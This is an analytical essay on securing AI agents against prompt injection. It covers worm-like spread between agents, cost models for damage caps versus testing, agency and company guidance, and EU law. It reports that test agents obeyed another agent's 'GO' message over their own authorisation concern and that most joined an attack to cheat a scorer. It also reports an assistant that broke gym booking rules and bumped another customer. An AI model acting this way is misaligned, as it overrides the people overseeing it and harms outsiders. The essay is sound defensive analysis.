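Green raises a problem that stronger isolation of each agent would not solve. A computer worm needs a message that takes over a machine and a machine that passes the message on. He concludes that OpenAI's agents supplied both in the Hugging Face case, because agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did.

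In the passage Willison quotes, Green replaces the cache with e-mail, Slack or shared documents, and the test agents with personal assistants that belong to different people. Even in a flawless sandbox, each assistant would still read messages from other assistants and send its own, because its owner wants it to. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown models passing on self-copying injections in tests, though he knows of no case outside tests.

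OpenAI's records support the claim that agents influence one another. One agent stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission and continued. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

The comparison with personal assistants has limits. The agents on the board were all running the same test, many of them faced impossible tasks, and they lacked the safeguards of public products. A message about cheating the scorer was useful to almost all of them, but an assistant that books travel has no such reason to act on a stranger's message. Some agents also read the board, described the attack as unethical and left. How far an attack would spread among ordinary assistants is therefore uncertain. It depends on the two quantities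 in the earlier outbreak formula, which are how many others each agent contacts and how often a contact succeeds.

A company can reduce both. OpenAI has begun training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, which lowers the chance that a contact succeeds. A company can also treat every place where one agent can write and another can read as a network connection, even if nobody designed it for messages. At the retailer, if the reader agent can add an order note and the refund agent can read it, the reader agent can send messages to the refund agent, however well their virtual machines are isolated.

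## How much usefulness is protection worth?

The retailer could close the channel between its two agents by removing order notes, but its support staff rely on those notes. Most limits on an agent similarly sacrifice some usefulness. CaMeL's strict mode, for instance, stopped every false-fact attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

Security agencies in five countries would withhold broad access from agents until protection improves. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the benefits already justify wider access, as long as something outside the model limits the damage. The two sides recommend many of the same controls, but they disagree about whether a company that has installed them should give an agent sensitive work.

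### What a cap on damage saves

The support assistant can illustrate the choice. All the figures are invented. The assistant meets 50 malicious messages a month, and 2% of them succeed. Each success costs the retailer $400,000 if the assistant has no limits and $5,000 if it has them. The expected monthly loss is:

expected loss = *n* × *p* × *D*

Here *n* is the number of malicious messages, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *D* is the damage from each success. The retailer could pay for testing that halves *p*, or for limits that reduce *D*.

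| Measure | Calculation | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 0.02 × $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Halve the success rate | 50 × 0.01 × $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Cap the damage | 50 × 0.02 × $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Both | 50 × 0.01 × $5,000 | $2,500 |

To match the cap by testing alone, the retailer would have to cut the success rate to 0.025%, or one message in 4,000. Once the cap is in place, halving the success rate saves only another $2,500.

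If the assistant saves employees five minutes on each of 6,000 messages a month, and their time costs $30 an hour, it saves the retailer $15,000 a month. Without limits, attacks cost the retailer far more than that, even after testing has halved their success rate, so it would be much better off with no assistant. With the cap, the retailer's net gain is $10,000 a month. If the limits also sent a third of the messages back to employees, the net gain would still be about $5,000.

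The result depends heavily on the attackers' success rate. At 0.075%, the assistant would break even without any limits. Anthropic has published a rate of about 0.1% for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not far above that. But the rate rises when attackers adapt and try again, and the retailer cannot know how persistent its attackers will be.

### When one attack works every time

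An attacker who finds a text that works will send it again. Suppose all 50 messages in a month carry the same text, which has a 2% chance of working on the assistant, and if it works once, it works all 50 times. The average loss is still $400,000 a month, because the retailer has a 2% chance of losing 50 × $400,000, or $20 million. But it now loses the full $20 million in 2% of months and nothing in the other 98%, whereas with independent messages at least one attack succeeds in 64% of months.

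| With one shared text | No measures | Success rate halved | Damage capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss | $400,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of a bad month | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Loss in a bad month | $20 million | $20 million | $250,000 |

Halving the attack success rate makes a bad month happen about once in eight years instead of once in four, but each bad month still costs just as much. If a $20 million loss would bankrupt the retailer, the cap is worth more than it appears from the averages.

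A shared text also makes quick repair more valuable, since one repair stops every later copy, but someone has to notice the first few thefts. If the retailer does and blocks the text after five messages, a bad month costs $2 million instead of $20 million. The average loss falls to $40,000, a much better result than halving the success rate.

The cap can also be worth less than the table shows. If every successful attack steals the same customer database, the second theft adds little damage. A bad month without limits then costs about $400,000, or $8,000 a month on average. With the cap, 50 successful attacks that each harm a different customer still cost $250,000, or $5,000 a month on average, so the cap saves only $3,000 a month. The retailer therefore needs to estimate how losses add up as well as how large each one is.

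### When testing is the better purchase

Some actions are useful only if they are powerful. A security agent that disconnects infected computers within seconds cannot wait for a person to approve each disconnection, and it could not stop an outbreak if it were allowed to disconnect only one machine. If the best available limit protects a few vital servers and lowers the damage of a successful attack from $400,000 to $300,000, it saves $100,000 a month with the same 50 attacks and 2% success rate. Testing that halves the success rate saves $200,000, so if the two cost the same, the company should pay for testing first.

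Limits can also cost more than they save when attacks are rare. Using the same figures, an internal agent that receives one malicious message a year has an expected loss of about $670 a month. A cap that costs $1,000 a month in lost work would not pay for itself on average, although a cautious company might still adopt it to avoid a single large loss.

Testing keeps much of its value after a company has capped the damage, because the cap may not work. If there is a 5% chance that someone has misconfigured it, the expected loss is:

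0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $400,000 = $24,750

Most of that comes from the small chance of a broken cap. Finding and fixing the fault through testing saves $19,750 a month, about eight times as much as halving the attack success rate when the cap works. The retailer's testers should therefore attack the limits first.

### Official advice to hold back

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) makes the case for caution. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US agencies CISA and NSA, and their counterparts in Canada and New Zealand. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the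 task may be safer.

One of their scenarios closely resembles the retailer's assistant. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up customers' accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Together, these weaknesses let the attacker steal data and manipulate payments, even though no single control fails badly.

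The agencies recommend that organisations start an agent with a narrow set of actions, keep evaluating it, and widen or withdraw its autonomy according to the results. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, should always need it. The agencies also recommend regular red teaming, but they warn that current evaluations only partly reflect real deployments and can miss critical problems. Until methods and standards mature, they would prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

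Taken literally, this advice would rule out the support assistant, because customers' names, addresses and complaints are sensitive data. Yet the agencies also describe controls for high-stakes actions and note that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence. Much of their advice is therefore useful mainly to organisations that have gone further than the agencies recommend. The agencies do not estimate what an organisation loses by waiting, so readers cannot tell from the advice whether waiting is worthwhile.

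David C, a specialist at the NCSC, argues that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all safeguards, it may be a poor use of a language model. He also warns that companies risk repeating with prompt injection a mistake they made with SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had protected them, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their software before they learn to design for the weakness.

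SQL injection had a complete fix, though website developers were slow to adopt it. Prompt injection may never have one, so a company that waits for a fix may wait forever. It could reasonably wait for better limits, clearer standards and more experience of what goes wrong.

Some of those limits would make AI systems much less useful. One is the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the person who proposed this rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". How much usefulness is lost depends on the job. When the support assistant reads Ana's message, it can still do what Ana could do herself, such as checking or cancelling her own order, and most support work needs little more. An assistant that sorts the mail strangers send to an executive would lose nearly all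 its privileges.

### What NIST has and has not provided

In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and warned that unchecked risks could hold back their use. Commenters widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to adoption, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Even the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, predicts in its *NIST RFI Response Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that companies and the public would adopt agents more readily if developers dealt with the security problems.

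The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new regime, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. NIST has begun to do this through "overlays", which adapt its large catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* shows how early the work is. On 20 October 2026 the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals, and the only outline open for discussion covered predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.)

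A week later NIST published ten principles for agent identity. Each agent should have its own accountable identity and minimal, temporary access that a company can revoke, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten. A company trying to follow all of this advice may find that some of the tools it needs do not exist.

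### The companies' case for wider access

Anthropic argues that refusing to deploy an agent also has a downside, which grows as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. It concludes that the balance now tips heavily towards adoption, as long as engineers can limit the damage an agent can do. Anthropic applied the same test in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the possible damage was too great. It expected models of similar ability to become suitable for wider release as defenders strengthened critical systems.

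Limiting what an agent can do need not make it much less useful. Anthropic points out that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if it can read a database but not change live data. Claude Cowork can let an agent read and edit the files in a folder but not delete them. The agent can still do most office work, though it could ruin a file by overwriting it.

OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private project. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it cannot deploy it. Suppose the project contains an instruction to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The project's rules block both actions. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach the live product. The company loses little, because many developers already have a colleague review their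 changes.

OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can drive employees to less governed tools. The retailer's figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the limits annoy some employees so much that a tenth of the mail, including five of the 50 malicious messages, goes through an uncapped assistant on someone's personal account. The expected loss is then:

(45 × 0.02 × $5,000) + (5 × 0.02 × $400,000) = $44,500

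That is almost nine times the loss when everyone uses the capped assistant. OpenAI would address this by telling operators which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It would also widen an agent's access as a company gathers evidence that the existing limits work, but only after someone has documented the likely failures and approved the wider access.

That procedure is close to the agencies' staged deployment, but the two sides differ over how much access an agent may eventually get. Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access that it could take down an internal service, and reports that its developers are more productive as a result. The agencies would not allow an agent broad access to a critical system. Anthropic employs the people who build the model and its containment, so its experience is weak evidence of what an ordinary retailer can manage safely.

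Both companies sell agents and earn more when customers use them for more work. Their argument still deserves an answer, because the arithmetic of a capped loss is the same whoever presents it. But evaluating it requires numbers for the benefits, the rate of successful attacks and the loss from each one. Anthropic gives attack success rates from a benchmark, but neither company quantifies the benefits or the losses. Trade groups have a similar interest. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, told NIST that blanket or overly prescriptive rules could make agents less useful without making them safer. TechNet, also a trade group, wants NIST's guidance to help companies deploy agents "securely and at scale", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

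### When other people bear the damage

A company that weighs only its own losses will tend to buy too little protection, because its agents can also harm people who never agreed to deal with them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

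The retailer faces the same problem on a larger scale. If thieves use stolen addresses to defraud its customers, much of the loss may never appear in its accounts. Suppose a capped success costs the retailer $5,000 and its customers another $20,000. The total expected loss is then $25,000 a month, more than the assistant's $15,000 benefit, although the retailer's own accounts show a profit. This is one reason for governments to set minimum requirements instead of leaving the choice to each company.

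Incidents during testing can also harm outsiders. Parnes (2026) counts roughly 30 incidents that laboratories have disclosed, about half of which reached outside parties, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Parnes, who co-founded a security company, objects that the US government's October guidance does not address those parties, but the guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), does tell laboratories to coordinate with the people affected.

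### Who has a legal duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The duty has applied since August 2025. The company's own staff may carry out the tests, so the Act does not generally require an independent audit.

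This duty falls on the model's supplier. The retailer only uses the model, so Article 55 does not require the retailer to attack its own assistant. The supplier's tests are also of the model alone, so they cannot cover the database credential and mail tool that the retailer connected to it.

Ordinary companies also have legal duties under Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it in proportion to the risk and lists regular testing of security controls among the measures. A retailer that gave an agent access to 40,000 customers' records and never tested the limits would struggle to defend that decision after a leak. But the article does not mention agents or specify what kind of attack a test should include.

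The American guidance described here is voluntary. NIST (2026) is using the replies to its January request to prepare guidelines. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directs, so a theft through prompt injection would not count.

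### Which controls companies use

Advice is much easier to find than records of what companies do. Commenters responding to NIST most often recommended least privilege, isolation and controls on running agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). These commenters chose to write to a government agency about security, so their recommendations do not show what a typical company has installed.

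Evidence from deployed agents suggests that people often don't follow this advice. NVIDIA's red team repeatedly found agents with unrestricted network connections and readable passwords, and new users let Claude Code work without approvals in about a fifth of sessions. Neither finding measures what share of companies use a particular control.

In a survey, security managers might also say that their companies limit agents' access without knowing whether the limits work. An independent auditor could take a random sample of deployed agents, try to send a decoy record from each one to an unapproved address, and publish the share of attempts that the controls blocked. The retailer could then replace the invented 5% chance of a broken cap with a measured one.
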